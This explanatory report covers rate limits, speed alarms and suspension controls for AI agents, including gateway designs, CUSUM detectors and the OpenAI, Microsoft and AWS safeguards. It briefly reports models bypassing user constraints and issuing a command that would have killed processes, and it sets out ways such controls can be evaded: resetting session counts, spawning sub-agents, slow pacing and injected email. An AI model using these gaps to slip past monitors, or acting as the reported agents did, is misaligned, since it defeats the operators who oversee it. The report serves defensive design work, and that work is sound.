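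The weights are accurate only if the gateway classifies actions correctly. Forwarding a message to a colleague uses the same tool as forwarding it to a stranger, so the gateway must read the address to assign the right weight. *Revisable by Design* also points out that a better model doesn't make an irreversible action any easier to undo. The operator has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

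### Counting agents together

If each agent has its own limit of one action a minute, 1,200 agents can take 1,200 actions a minute without any of them exceeding its limit. With a burst allowance of 20 each, they could take 24,000 actions almost at once. To prevent this, an operator has to cap their combined action rate.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for monitoring agents' combined activity, because one agent moving data or money quickly may be harmless, while vast numbers doing so could crash a server or a stock market. Each agent would carry an identifier so that a monitoring system could track which agents interact and raise a flag when a measure of their collective activity passes a threshold. Running a large number of sub-agents (agents started by another agent) could also raise a flag. One possible response is to pause the activity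 until the company running the agent has verified that the user approves, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. Chan and colleagues presented these as options for further study and did not test them.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes 50 purchasing agents, each with its own cap, that see the same jump in a supplier's price and all decide to buy at once. In its experiments, checks on individual purchases let the group exceed its overall risk limit by a factor of 2.4 on average, and by a factor of 48 with a thousand agents. A running total of the group's irreversible exposure kept every run within the limit. It also allowed more useful work than an equally safe flat cap, because different actions added different amounts to the total.

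Which actions to count together depends on the threat. Counting by owner would catch one person's 50 agents even if they spread their emails over several mail services. If 50 companies' agents all flooded the same supplier, only a limit at the supplier would catch it. A cap on a whole system covers both cases within that system, but a few busy agents can use it up and lock out the rest. Microsoft's gateway has both per-agent and system-wide limits. Its tutorial sets them at 10 requests a second for each agent and 100 for the system, so ten runaway agents could still take the entire capacity.

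Adding up actions across a user's agents requires records of who started each one. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching information to each agent's identifier, including its user and whether another agent deployed it. They also warn that there are no good methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent. A tool provider sees only the calls that reach its own service, and agents that people run on their own hardware may bypass the scheme entirely. There is a precedent in finance, where the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on large traders so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers. Keeping such records for agents raises privacy concerns, because a complete record of a person's agents may reveal most of what that person does.

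### Shared budgets

An operator can also limit a group by giving the first agent an allowance that it must divide among any agents it starts (its children). In *Agent Contracts* (2026), the children's budgets may not add up to more than the parent's. The rule works for token buckets too. Suppose a parent with b = 20 and r = 10 a minute gives its whole allowance to four children, each with b = 5 and r = 2.5. In t minutes, they can together take at most 4 × 5 + 4 × 2.5 × t = 20 + 10t actions, the same limit as the parent alone. But a busy child can't use an idle child's share. If all four draw on a single bucket instead, a busy child can use what the others leave, but every call has to reach the same counter.

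*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that such a rule keeps the total use by all agents within the original budget, however often they retry, because retries draw on the same pool. The proof assumes that the software tracks each agent's use correctly. A small mistake in an early version of the *Concordat* framework made it possible to break the rule. When an agent hands over work, the framework moves part of its budget to the child. The early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tool calls could give a child −50 and end up with 150. The developers fixed this in the next version.

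A limit passed from a parent agent to its children doesn't cap their combined use unless something keeps a running total. Zhu and Wang describe an identity system called AIP, in which each agent carries a signed credential with a spending ceiling that can only shrink as work passes down the chain. The ceiling applies to each credential separately, so a parent with a $100 limit can have two children with $100 credentials, who can spend $200 between them unless other software adds up the spending. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) has each child inherit what its parent has already used, with ceilings on quantities including irreversible effects, computing cost and "blast radius", a score for how much damage access to a resource could cause. He proves that a child can never reach more than its parent could. This contains a compromised child, but it doesn't by itself limit what several children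 do together.

Failures make actions harder to count. Zhu and Wang give the example of a task that is allowed two payments, one each by workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the software declares A dead and returns A's unit of the limit to the parent task. B uses that unit to make another payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The workers have made three payments under a limit of two, although each step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang's solution keeps the unit reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or failed, and never reuses it if no proof arrives, so some legitimate work may never get done.

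Zhu and Wang also prove that no such system can keep a shared unit of the budget available to two groups of agents cut off from each other by a network fault without the risk that both will spend it. The operator must divide the budget in advance or stop one group from spending until the connection returns. They tested their protocol with automated checks of a formal model and small experiments that included deliberate crashes. The guarantees hold only if every protected action goes through the gateway. *Token Budgets*, earlier work that they cite, documented 63 budget overruns in production systems.

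### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft describes its toolkit as emergency controls for agents that "go rogue", such as an agent stuck in an endless loop of tool calls or a research agent that calls privileged services it has no reason to use. The toolkit is therefore a safety design, although its token buckets are a standard way to keep web services available. It assigns each agent to one of four privilege levels, called rings, and gives more trusted agents higher limits. The last column of the table below applies b + rt to one minute.

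| Ring | Sustained rate | Burst allowance | Most requests in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, for new or untrusted agents | 5 a second | 10 | 310 |
| Standard | 20 a second | 40 | 1,240 |
| Privileged | 50 a second | 100 | 3,100 |
| Root, for infrastructure | 100 a second | 200 | 6,200 |

These defaults would stop a loop that makes thousands of calls a second, but they would give a human supervisor very little time to intervene. Even the sandbox limit would hardly slow the agent in the previous section that took 300 actions a minute. Operators can change the limits, and will need to if they want more time.

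Sub-agents start one ring below their parent, which limits each one's request rate but not their combined rate. A standard agent allowed 20 requests a second could start ten sandbox agents allowed 5 each, bringing the total to 70 a second. The tutorial's system-wide limit of 100 a second would allow this.

The toolkit also has a speed alarm, which scores an agent by dividing its recent call rate by an expected rate. The alarm multiplies the score if the agent is calling into a more privileged ring, and blocks the agent at a score of 10. In the tutorial's complete example, the expected rate is 10 calls a second, and the limiter refuses excess calls before the alarm counts them. A standard agent making ordinary calls can therefore average at most about 21 calls a second over the alarm's one-minute window, for a score of about 2. With these settings, the limiter would prevent the alarm from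 ever blocking a standard or sandbox agent.

Another rule in the example would also catch a fast agent. It terminates any agent that exceeds the limit after more than 10 refusals. A sandbox agent that makes ten calls a second empties its bucket in two seconds and then collects five refusals a second, so it would be terminated after about four seconds. Nothing in the example resets the count during a session, so a useful agent that exceeds the limit once an hour would also be terminated within a day.

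### Amazon's gateway

On 6 August 2026, Amazon added two controls to AgentCore, its platform for running agents, according to *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* (Kamino, 2026). AWS designed the gateway's rate limits mainly to control costs and maintain availability. Its announcement gives the example of an agent that retries a failing tool all night and uses up its budget, and AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* mentions keeping services available during traffic spikes.

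The limits can cover requests per second or minute, text tokens per minute and simultaneous connections. Operators choose how to group the traffic, for instance by user, tool or target, and a request must pass every limit that applies to it. Grouping by user is a cost control that also caps the combined rate of all that person's agents, as long as their calls go through the gateway. An operator can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, but the change takes up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway, so a caller making 300 requests a minute could make up to 150 more. No window is longer than a minute, so these limits can't serve as a daily quota.

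The other control, described in AWS's *Temporal policies*, is closer to a safety measure. Its rules take account of what an agent has already done in a session. A rule can count actions or add up amounts over up to 24 hours, and the gateway refuses any action that no rule permits. AWS's announcement mentions an agent that places a series of orders, each just below the amount that needs approval. If approval starts at $500 and the agent keeps placing $450 orders, a rule that caps the total at $2,000 would permit four orders and block the fifth, whether the agent placed them in a minute or over a whole day.

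Each session has its own count, and AWS warns that starting a new session starts a new count. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that can start sessions itself can place four more orders each time. To prevent this, the operator needs separate software to issue the identifiers. Changing the rules also ends any open sessions, so an operator who tightens the cap during an incident resets the count. Because the gateway's rate limits cover at most a minute, neither control can limit a user to $2,000 a day across all sessions. The payment service would have to enforce that limit.

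## How unusually fast action sequences are detected

A gateway that counts an agent's actions to cap them can use the same counts to raise a speed alarm. To set the alarm, the operator needs to know how fast the agent normally works. Several research groups published measurements of this in 2026, mostly to help data centres run agents more cheaply.

### How fast agents normally work

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in their daily work. The logs cover 432,510 tool calls in 4,265 sessions. A session is one continuing conversation with the agent and can stay open for days. The agents spent 2,783 hours working on requests and averaged about 2.6 tool calls a minute during that time.

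Few minutes match that average. In a typical step, the model takes about five seconds to choose an action and the tool finishes in a fraction of a second, so an agent can make about 12 calls a minute when no tool is slow. When it starts something slow, such as a long test, it makes no calls for several minutes. Calls lasting more than a minute were only 4% of the total but took up 85% of all tool time. Errico's figure of hundreds of tool calls a minute is well above anything typical here. Reaching 300 would take about 25 of these agents running at full speed at the same time.

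The average also depends on which minutes the operator includes. If we include the time the agents spent waiting for a person, the rate falls to about 0.2 calls a minute, because human pauses made up 92% of session time. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found a similar pattern in one day's traffic from a deployed coding agent, where the median session was executing something for only 20% of its lifetime. An operator who averages over whole sessions will get a baseline that almost any agent exceeds while it is working.

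Agents that do other kinds of work keep a similar pace. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied four Microsoft 365 services and found a median gap of 6 to 10 seconds between calls in each. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from a large platform for general-purpose agents. When an agent was working through a series of tool calls, the median time between the starts of its model requests was 8.3 seconds, but one gap in ten was longer than 51 seconds.

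| Trace | Median gap between calls | Calls in the median session | Calls in the top 1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents (Zhu and colleagues) | About 5 seconds | 25 tool calls | At least 1,438 |
| Microsoft research agent (Arya and colleagues) | 6–10 seconds | 13 model calls | At least 160 |
| Microsoft chat service (Arya and colleagues) | 6–10 seconds | 3 model calls | At least 52 |
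| General-purpose agents (Zheng and colleagues) | 8.3 seconds | 2 model calls | At least 250 |

Model calls are a fair proxy for actions, since Zhu and colleagues found an average of 1.2 tool calls per model call. The research agent and the chat service differ far more in how long they run than in how fast they act, so an alarm on total actions would flag different sessions than an alarm on velocity.

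Sessions also vary widely in size. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, the largest 5% of sessions produced 56% of all requests. Averages from one group of users may not fit another. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, averages 45.6 tool calls per session, compared with 101.4 in TraceLab.

Some published gaps are much shorter than these. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median interval between an agent's requests is close to zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people. Much of the difference may come from whether the gap before a request is measured from the start or the end of the previous one. Zheng and colleagues got 8.3 seconds measuring from the start, but only about one second measuring from the end. An operator who borrows a baseline from another paper could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

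### Why the baseline moves

An agent's speed depends on the type of task because some tools are much slower than others. Chang and colleagues ran Claude Code on six categories of request. The model accounted for up to 90% of the time in some categories, and tools accounted for up to 84% in others. Speed can vary just as much within one task. In a single coding run, installing a software package took 171 times as long as a quick text edit. In the Claude Code traces in *CacheWise* (2026), the intervals between requests also vary widely because some tools take longer than others.

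A faster model can raise an agent's baseline speed even when its work stays the same. Chang and colleagues measured one model at 21 text tokens a second and a lighter version of it at 51. If an agent's average step consists of 9 seconds of model time and 1 second of tool time, it takes 6 actions a minute. Switching to the lighter model would cut each step to 4.7 seconds, assuming model time shrinks in proportion, and raise the rate to nearly 13 actions a minute. Another agent that starts at the same rate but spends 84% of each step on tool time would reach only 6.6. A speed alarm that doesn't account for the change of model would register a sudden doubling of the first agent's speed.

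Sub-agents working in parallel also raise aggregate velocity, although this seems uncommon in ordinary traffic. Zheng and colleagues found that only 0.225% of pairs of requests that branched from the same point in a task overlapped in time. But parallel work is legitimate, and Chang and colleagues mention research agents that run dozens of searches at once.

Some agents' normal activity varies with the time of day. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. Tasks started by people followed the working day, while those started by other software were spread more evenly. A separate baseline for each hour would therefore suit an assistant used by office staff better than one that runs on a schedule.

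### A fixed threshold

The simplest detector counts the actions in each minute and raises an alarm when the count reaches a fixed number. Estimating how often it raises false alarms requires a model of normal traffic. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate.

Suppose an agent averages 6 calls a minute and the alarm threshold is 15. Under the Poisson model, the agent makes 15 or more calls in about 0.14% of minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an agent that runs round the clock sets off about two false alarms a day. A company with 500 such agents gets about 1,000 false alarms a day.

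Raising the threshold to 20 cuts that to about four a day for the whole company, but modest increases in speed take much longer to detect. If an agent doubles its rate to 12 calls a minute, the alarm takes an average of 4.4 minutes to go off with a threshold of 15 and 47 minutes with a threshold of 20. An agent that jumps to 300 calls a minute crosses either threshold within four seconds, provided the counter checks after every call instead of waiting for the minute to end.

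Real traffic is much less regular than the Poisson model. Suppose the agent spends half its minutes working, at an average of 11 calls a minute, and the other half mostly waiting, at an average of 1. The average is still 6, but 7.3% of minutes now contain 15 or more calls, which means about 105 false alarms a day from each agent and more than 50,000 from all 500. These rates are invented, but a coding agent that alternates between making 12 quick calls a minute and waiting for a long test behaves similarly.

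### A baseline for each agent

A second method compares each count with the same agent's history:

*score = (count this minute − the agent's mean count) / the agent's standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much the agent's counts usually vary. It is about 2.4 calls for the steady agent and about 5.6 for the bursty one. With the alarm set at a score of 3.6, the steady agent still triggers it at 15 calls a minute, but the bursty agent doesn't trigger it until 27. False alarms from 500 bursty agents fall from more than 50,000 a day to about 12.

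The drawback is that a bursty agent can do more harm before anyone is alerted. If it goes wrong and settles at 20 calls a minute, more than three times its usual average, the alarm takes a mean of about 13 minutes to go off. Operators can reduce this delay by keeping separate baselines for different tasks, or by leaving out the minutes when the agent is waiting. But each separate baseline needs its own history, which a new agent doesn't have.

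The history also goes out of date. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector that compares an agent's runs with a set of trusted ones. On an agent handling airline tasks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.818. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.793 when the agent's output became more random and the trusted set stayed the same. Updating the trusted set raised it to 0.814. Both the drop and the change to the agent were small. A new model that doubled the agent's speed would probably cause a much larger drop for a detector whose baseline measured speed.

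### A moving average

A moving average smooths out brief bursts by combining each new count with the counts before it. The most common version gives recent minutes more weight:

*new average = w × count this minute + (1 − w) × old average*

The alarm goes off when the average crosses a threshold. With w = 0.2, a starting average of 6 and a threshold of 9, a single minute with 20 calls raises the average to only 8.8, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If the agent instead doubles its rate to 12 calls a minute and keeps it there, the average typically passes 9 in the fourth minute. A smaller w reduces false alarms from short bursts but delays the response to a lasting change. The delay hardly matters for a very large jump, since one minute at 300 calls raises the average to about 65.

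Some operators use a moving average as the baseline so that it adjusts to new models and tasks. But the baseline also rises when an agent speeds up gradually, so an attacker who can control the agent's pace could speed up the agent slightly every hour and never depart far from the recent average.

*Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes another problem, which affects averages that fade at a fixed rate in clock time but update only when the agent acts. Suppose an old reading loses half its weight every ten minutes. More than 99% of the old average survives from one action to the next if the agent acts every five seconds, but less than 2% survives if it acts once an hour. The same setting therefore produces an alarm that responds very slowly for the first agent and one that is barely affected by earlier readings for the second. Counting actions once a minute, whether or not the agent has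 acted, avoids this.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until they amount to something. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. After each minute the detector updates a running total S:

*S = max(0, S + x − k)*

Here x is the number of calls in that minute and k is an allowance, set somewhat above the normal rate. When x is below k, S falls, but never below zero, so a quiet hour does not offset a later burst of calls. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

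The allowance determines how small a change the detector can pick up. A common choice is halfway between the normal rate and the lowest rate the operator wants to catch. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) uses this rule to detect data centres whose power use rises together. If an agent normally makes 6 calls a minute and the operator wants to catch a doubling to 12, the operator would set k = 9.

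Suppose h = 12, and the agent makes 7, 5 and 8 calls in three normal minutes. Each count is below 9, so S stays at zero. Then something goes wrong, and the next four counts are 12, 14, 11 and 13. S rises to 3, 8, 10 and 14, and the alarm goes off in the last of these four minutes. None of these counts would have crossed a fixed threshold of 15.

The table compares this with the fixed thresholds, using the steady Poisson agent and a company with 500 such agents. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

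| Detector | False alarms a day | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 15 | About 1,000 | 4.4 minutes |
| Fixed threshold of 20 | About 4 | 47 minutes |
| CUSUM with k = 9 and h = 12 | About 20 | About 5 minutes |

CUSUM is nearly as quick as the lower threshold and has about one-fiftieth of the false alarms. Raising CUSUM's own threshold, h, reduces false alarms much faster than it adds delay. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which proposes a CUSUM detector for groups of agents, notes that the delay grows at most in proportion to h. In this example, increasing h from 12 to 15 adds about one minute of delay and cuts false alarms by a factor of roughly ten.

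These results depend on each minute's count being independent of the last. When the bursty agent starts a long stretch of work at 11 calls a minute, S grows by about 2 each minute, and the alarm typically goes off after six or seven minutes of normal activity. The switch to a lighter model described above would set off the alarm within minutes for every agent that sped up to 13 calls a minute. Even with this detector, the operator would have to measure the baseline only during working periods and reset it whenever the model changes.

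### When real problems are rare

All these methods can detect unusually fast agents, but the probability that such an agent is doing harm also depends on how common harmful sessions are.

Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is unsafe, and that an alarm goes off in 60% of unsafe sessions and 1% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has established the real ones for speed alarms. In a million sessions, 100 are unsafe and the alarm catches 60 of them. It also goes off in 9,999 of the 999,900 safe sessions. Only 60 of the 10,059 alarms, or about 0.6%, come from unsafe sessions. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operator spends about 14 hours on checks for every unsafe session caught.

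Even if the alarm caught all 100 unsafe sessions, only 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real while still catching 60% of unsafe sessions, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.006%. If unsafe sessions were more common, at 1 in 100, about 38% of the alarms would be real even with a 1% false-alarm rate.

An alarm can be useful even if only 0.6% of the sessions it flags are unsafe. A flagged session is still about 60 times as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random, so the alarm can be used to choose which sessions get a closer, more resource-intensive check. If a second check had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 26% of the sessions flagged by both would be unsafe. A second measure of speed would not achieve this, because a legitimate burst of actions would probably set off both.

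*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also finds that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates, and advises setting the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle. *Recursive Governance* (2026) argues against using the same threshold to request human review and to take an agent offline, because the consequences of a mistake are very different in each case. Its detector sends an agent for review when a measure of drift exceeds a limit, and quarantines it only above one and a half times that limit. The two levels cleanly separated normal agents from altered ones in a simulation, which is weak evidence about real agents. Still, the argument for two levels also applies to speed, particularly when a wrong suspension would interrupt someone's work.

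### What published detectors measure

Some failures should be visible in an agent's speed. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents go wrong, lists "message storms", in which agents flood one another with messages, and endless chains of delegation. It also lists agents that stop too early, choose the wrong tool or act on an invented fact, and these failures don't require unusual speed. Most published detectors look for trouble in the order and content of an agent's actions.

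*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from an agent's normal runs which tools usually follow which. It then uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. For example, a clinic agent should look up a patient's symptoms before recommending a department, and it should not send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. The detector uses the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls but not their timing.

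Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchasing requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs generated for each. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. Both figures were about 93% on the purchasing agent. Removing the part that breaks runs into short standard sequences lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) on the clinic agent from 0.965 to 0.756, so detection evidently depends heavily on the order of actions. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 sequences that testers had deliberately disrupted.

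The share of correct alarms was high because abnormal runs were common in the test. The published scores imply that about half the runs were abnormal and that about 3% of the normal runs triggered false alarms. If only 1 run in 10,000 were abnormal, about 0.3% of the alarms would be real.

In the same dataset, an alarm on unusually long runs would have tended to miss the malicious ones. The clinic agent averaged 4.7 tool calls in normal runs but only 3.4 in runs that followed new, malicious sequences. For the purchasing agent, the averages were 9.0 and 7.3. The other abnormal runs, which followed familiar sequences with subtle errors, were longer than normal. Velocity could have shown a different pattern, but the published results do not include it.

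Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detection based on the outline of a session with detection based on its text. The outline consisted of tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the inputs, again without timing. On tasks that were not in the training data, the outline alone gave an AUROC of about 0.64, while the text of the calls and responses gave 0.89 or more. Zavrak argues that attackers mostly change what passes through a tool and leave the pattern of calls unchanged. However, all the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the detector may also have learned patterns specific to that model. It classifies a session only after the session has ended, so it can't shorten the intervention delay.

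Zavrak found that the outline detector scored far higher, at 0.90, when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because it had partly memorised which tools each task used. A speed alarm could fail in the same way if it learned which training tasks are slow and which are fast, then flagged any new task that happens to be fast.

Narrow training data can also make a detector flag ordinary work. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) describes a detector that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless runs. Despite the word "temporal" in its title, the paper attributes these false alarms to sequences of steps, not speed. About 90% of the training data concerned attacks, and the model learned to associate multi-step work in general with malice.

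*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) did include timing among its 16 measurements, which covered how long each model call and the whole run took, as well as the numbers of steps, tools and text tokens. The best detector correctly classified 98% of runs by a stock-market assistant and 95% by a research and writing assistant. The numbers of steps and tools contributed most, while duration ranked lower.

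This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing speed, but the evidence is limited. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as faulty if it called any agent or tool more than once, so the number of calls was bound to predict the label well. They were also looking for failures such as loops and errors, not attacks. Nor does the duration of a run measure its velocity, since a run with 20 calls and a run with 200 can both last ten minutes.

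*CURA* (2026) also applies CUSUM, in this case to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It combines signals such as effort, the content of the agent's reasoning and changes on the screen into one running total. It caught 42.3% of failed runs, a median of 31 steps before they ended, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful ones. If a third of runs fail, about three-quarters of such alarms would be correct, so this could be a useful way to stop an agent from wasting time. But counting only the text tokens in each finished run gave an AUROC of 0.802, and the full combination was not significantly better, at 0.828. Failed runs tend to be long, which supports a quota or an alarm on total work but doesn't show whether failing agents are also faster.

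The most direct test of a speed-like signal is in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025), which inserted sudden increases in tool use and three other kinds of anomaly into the work of simulated agents. It reports that its method detected all four sooner than fixed thresholds or a moving average did. The experiment is useful for comparing detectors, but it can't establish whether harmful agents produce spikes in tool use, because the researchers inserted the spikes themselves.

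None of these studies isolates how much speed helps to detect harm, and no other study that does has been found. The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would compare a detector's results with and without action velocity, using timestamped logs of harmful and harmless runs on the same tasks, with the same models and tools. The logs would need to include legitimate bursts, such as the assistant that tells 400 conference guests about a room change, and hijacked agents that deliberately keep to a normal pace.

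## How automatic suspension and resumption work

A speed alarm only gives a warning, and the operator's software has to act on it. The software can slow the agent down, ask a person to approve its next actions, pause it, withdraw its access or shut it down permanently. Most speed alarms are likely to be false, so it makes sense to start with responses that are easy to undo. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a framework for governing agents, describes responses that escalate from limits on individual tool calls to a pause, then isolation from sensitive resources, and finally an irreversible kill switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends a similar range. It leaves deployers to set the thresholds in proportion to how serious the anomaly is.

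### Five responses

The triggers in this table are examples, and operators combine the responses in different ways.

| Response | Possible trigger | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The agent exceeds its usual rate | Everything, at a lower rate |
| Require approval | The agent tries something disruptive, or nobody can explain an alarm | Reading, and any action that needs no approval |
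| Pause with state kept | The agent reaches a fixed limit, such as ten emails in a minute | Jobs already handed to other systems, and child agents that nobody has traced |
| Revoke credentials | Somebody seems to have hijacked the agent | The agent's own process, which can no longer reach its tools |
| Terminate | The harm is severe, or the agent keeps tripping the breaker | Jobs already handed to other systems |

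*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a detailed design of the approval step for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running applications across many computers. When an agent requests a restart of an application that customers are using, the gateway holds the call and shows an engineer the requester, the reason, the exact command and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that command and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else. Agents can read logs without approval, but the system refuses all their deletions in the live environment.

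*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as saving the agent's state at the point where the software is checking an action, along with a condition for resuming and an optional time limit. When the condition is met or the time runs out, the agent continues from where it stopped. That works for a short technical check, but it is a poor default after a speed alarm, because the agent resumes without review if nobody looks at the alert in time. For a safety suspension, the job should end when the time runs out.

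AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that after an agent's process is stopped, the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions if the operator leaves its credentials valid. Podala Narasimha argues that once the operator has revoked the agent's identity, it doesn't matter if the process is still running, because every route to a tool goes through the gateway. This is right only if the agent has no other route, such as a password it has saved in a file.

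*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, combines several of these responses under the name "risk-adaptive quarantine". After an anomaly, the software blocks tools that change anything, requires human approval and sends the agent's output through a moderated channel. It also revokes short-lived credentials and restricts network access, but keeps the session for investigators. Meanwhile, the agent may continue in a dry run, proposing actions that never take effect.

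The dry run seems especially useful after a speed alarm. A reviewer could see whether the mailbox agent's next 20 messages announce a room change or forward the inbox to a stranger. In many jobs, though, a dry run only works for a few steps, because an agent that needs a real reply from a tool gets an invented one instead.

### What trips the breaker

Podala Narasimha's breaker trips after repeated failed repairs to the same object, after repeated refusals by the gateway, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. It then hands the incident to a person. None of these rules measures speed. His example is an agent that keeps restarting an application when the fault is in a database elsewhere, and each restart makes things worse. An agent that did this every ten minutes would trip the breaker after a few attempts but would never set off a speed alarm.

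In the same design, rate limits slow the loop until the breaker trips, each agent has a budget for changes per time window, and an abnormal call rate in the logs raises an alert. Podala Narasimha also considers a spike in refused calls a strong signal that an injection attack is under way. He bases all of this on reasoning from the design, reports no measurements, and leaves the experiments to future work.

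AWS relies more on baselines. It suggests measuring each agent's call rate, decision frequency, data volume and error rate, along with measures specific to its job, such as the number of emails a customer-support agent sends. When an anomaly passes a severity threshold, software isolates the agent without waiting for a person. AWS aims to do this within minutes of detection, compared with the hours it says manual quarantine can take. The operator still needs a cap to limit what the agent can do in those minutes.

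A suspension can also depend on what the agent is doing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions (the "trajectory") for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The monitor is an example of automatic suspension, but OpenAI's description does not mention speed, so it provides no evidence for speed alarms.

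OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It did not publish the counts or a false-alarm rate, and the replayed model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the missed actions was a single command, which a velocity limit would also have missed. The command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out.

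OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false triggers were frequent enough to be a nuisance. Letting the user decide helps because she knows what she asked for and can often recognise a false alarm at once. But she also wants the work finished, which may make her lenient.

### One suspension, step by step

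Suppose the mailbox agent reads a malicious email and starts forwarding messages to a stranger, one every two seconds. Its breaker trips at ten emails in a minute. The sequence below combines steps from several of these designs.

When the agent sends its tenth message 18 seconds after the first, the breaker trips. The gateway marks the agent as suspended and refuses all its further calls to any tool. If the gateway blocked only email, the agent could put the same text in a calendar invitation. The refusal should also end the agent's loop so that the agent doesn't keep retrying.

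Suppose ten emails have already passed through the gateway when the agent is suspended. The mail server has delivered seven, is still holding two, and has not confirmed the last. The software cancels the two held emails and checks the server's records for the unconfirmed one. It must not assume that the unconfirmed email failed, or the agent may send it again after resuming.

The software then has to find any child agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that interrupting an agent requires reliably tracking all the work it has started or delegated. If the mailbox agent has launched a helper to search attachments, the helper has its own identifier, so blocking the parent won't affect it.

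In AWS's sequence, the software first preserves evidence by copying the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations. It then denies the agent all access but keeps its account for investigators, and finally notifies other workflows so that they can switch to a fallback. The agent can keep acting during the copying, so if that takes a minute, the mailbox agent could forward another 30 messages. Refusing the agent's calls at the gateway before copying avoids this without destroying anything an investigator would need.

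A person now reviews the suspension and should see which rule tripped, what the agent did beforehand and what it had just read. If the agent was telling 400 conference guests about a room change, she can let it resume, but she will also have to grant an exception for this job or the breaker will trip another 39 times. If she isn't sure, she can let it resume with a limit of one email a minute and check again after five minutes.

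If she finds the malicious email, she ends the job. The saved state includes everything the agent has read, so resuming from it would give the model the attacker's instruction again, and the model might well carry on forwarding. The operator has to go back to a point before the agent opened the email, or start a new session, and replace any credentials that may have leaked. Memory that an agent keeps between sessions may also contain the instruction, so Podala Narasimha recommends storing that memory in a form that operators can roll back to an earlier time.

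Dehghantanha proposes measuring the intervention delay in drills. Operators would start a harmless infinite loop and time how long the automatic controls take to stop it. They would report the slowest drills as well as the median, because if a control usually takes five seconds but sometimes takes an hour, most of the damage will occur when it is slow. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter.

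*AGENTSAFE* gives an example of a strict target, in which a hospital requires its software to halt any unauthorised attempt to open a patient's records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. An agent taking 300 actions a minute acts every 200 milliseconds, so it could take about one more action before being halted. The target would still allow up to ten in every 10,000 attempts to be halted late or not at all.

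### Where suspension goes wrong

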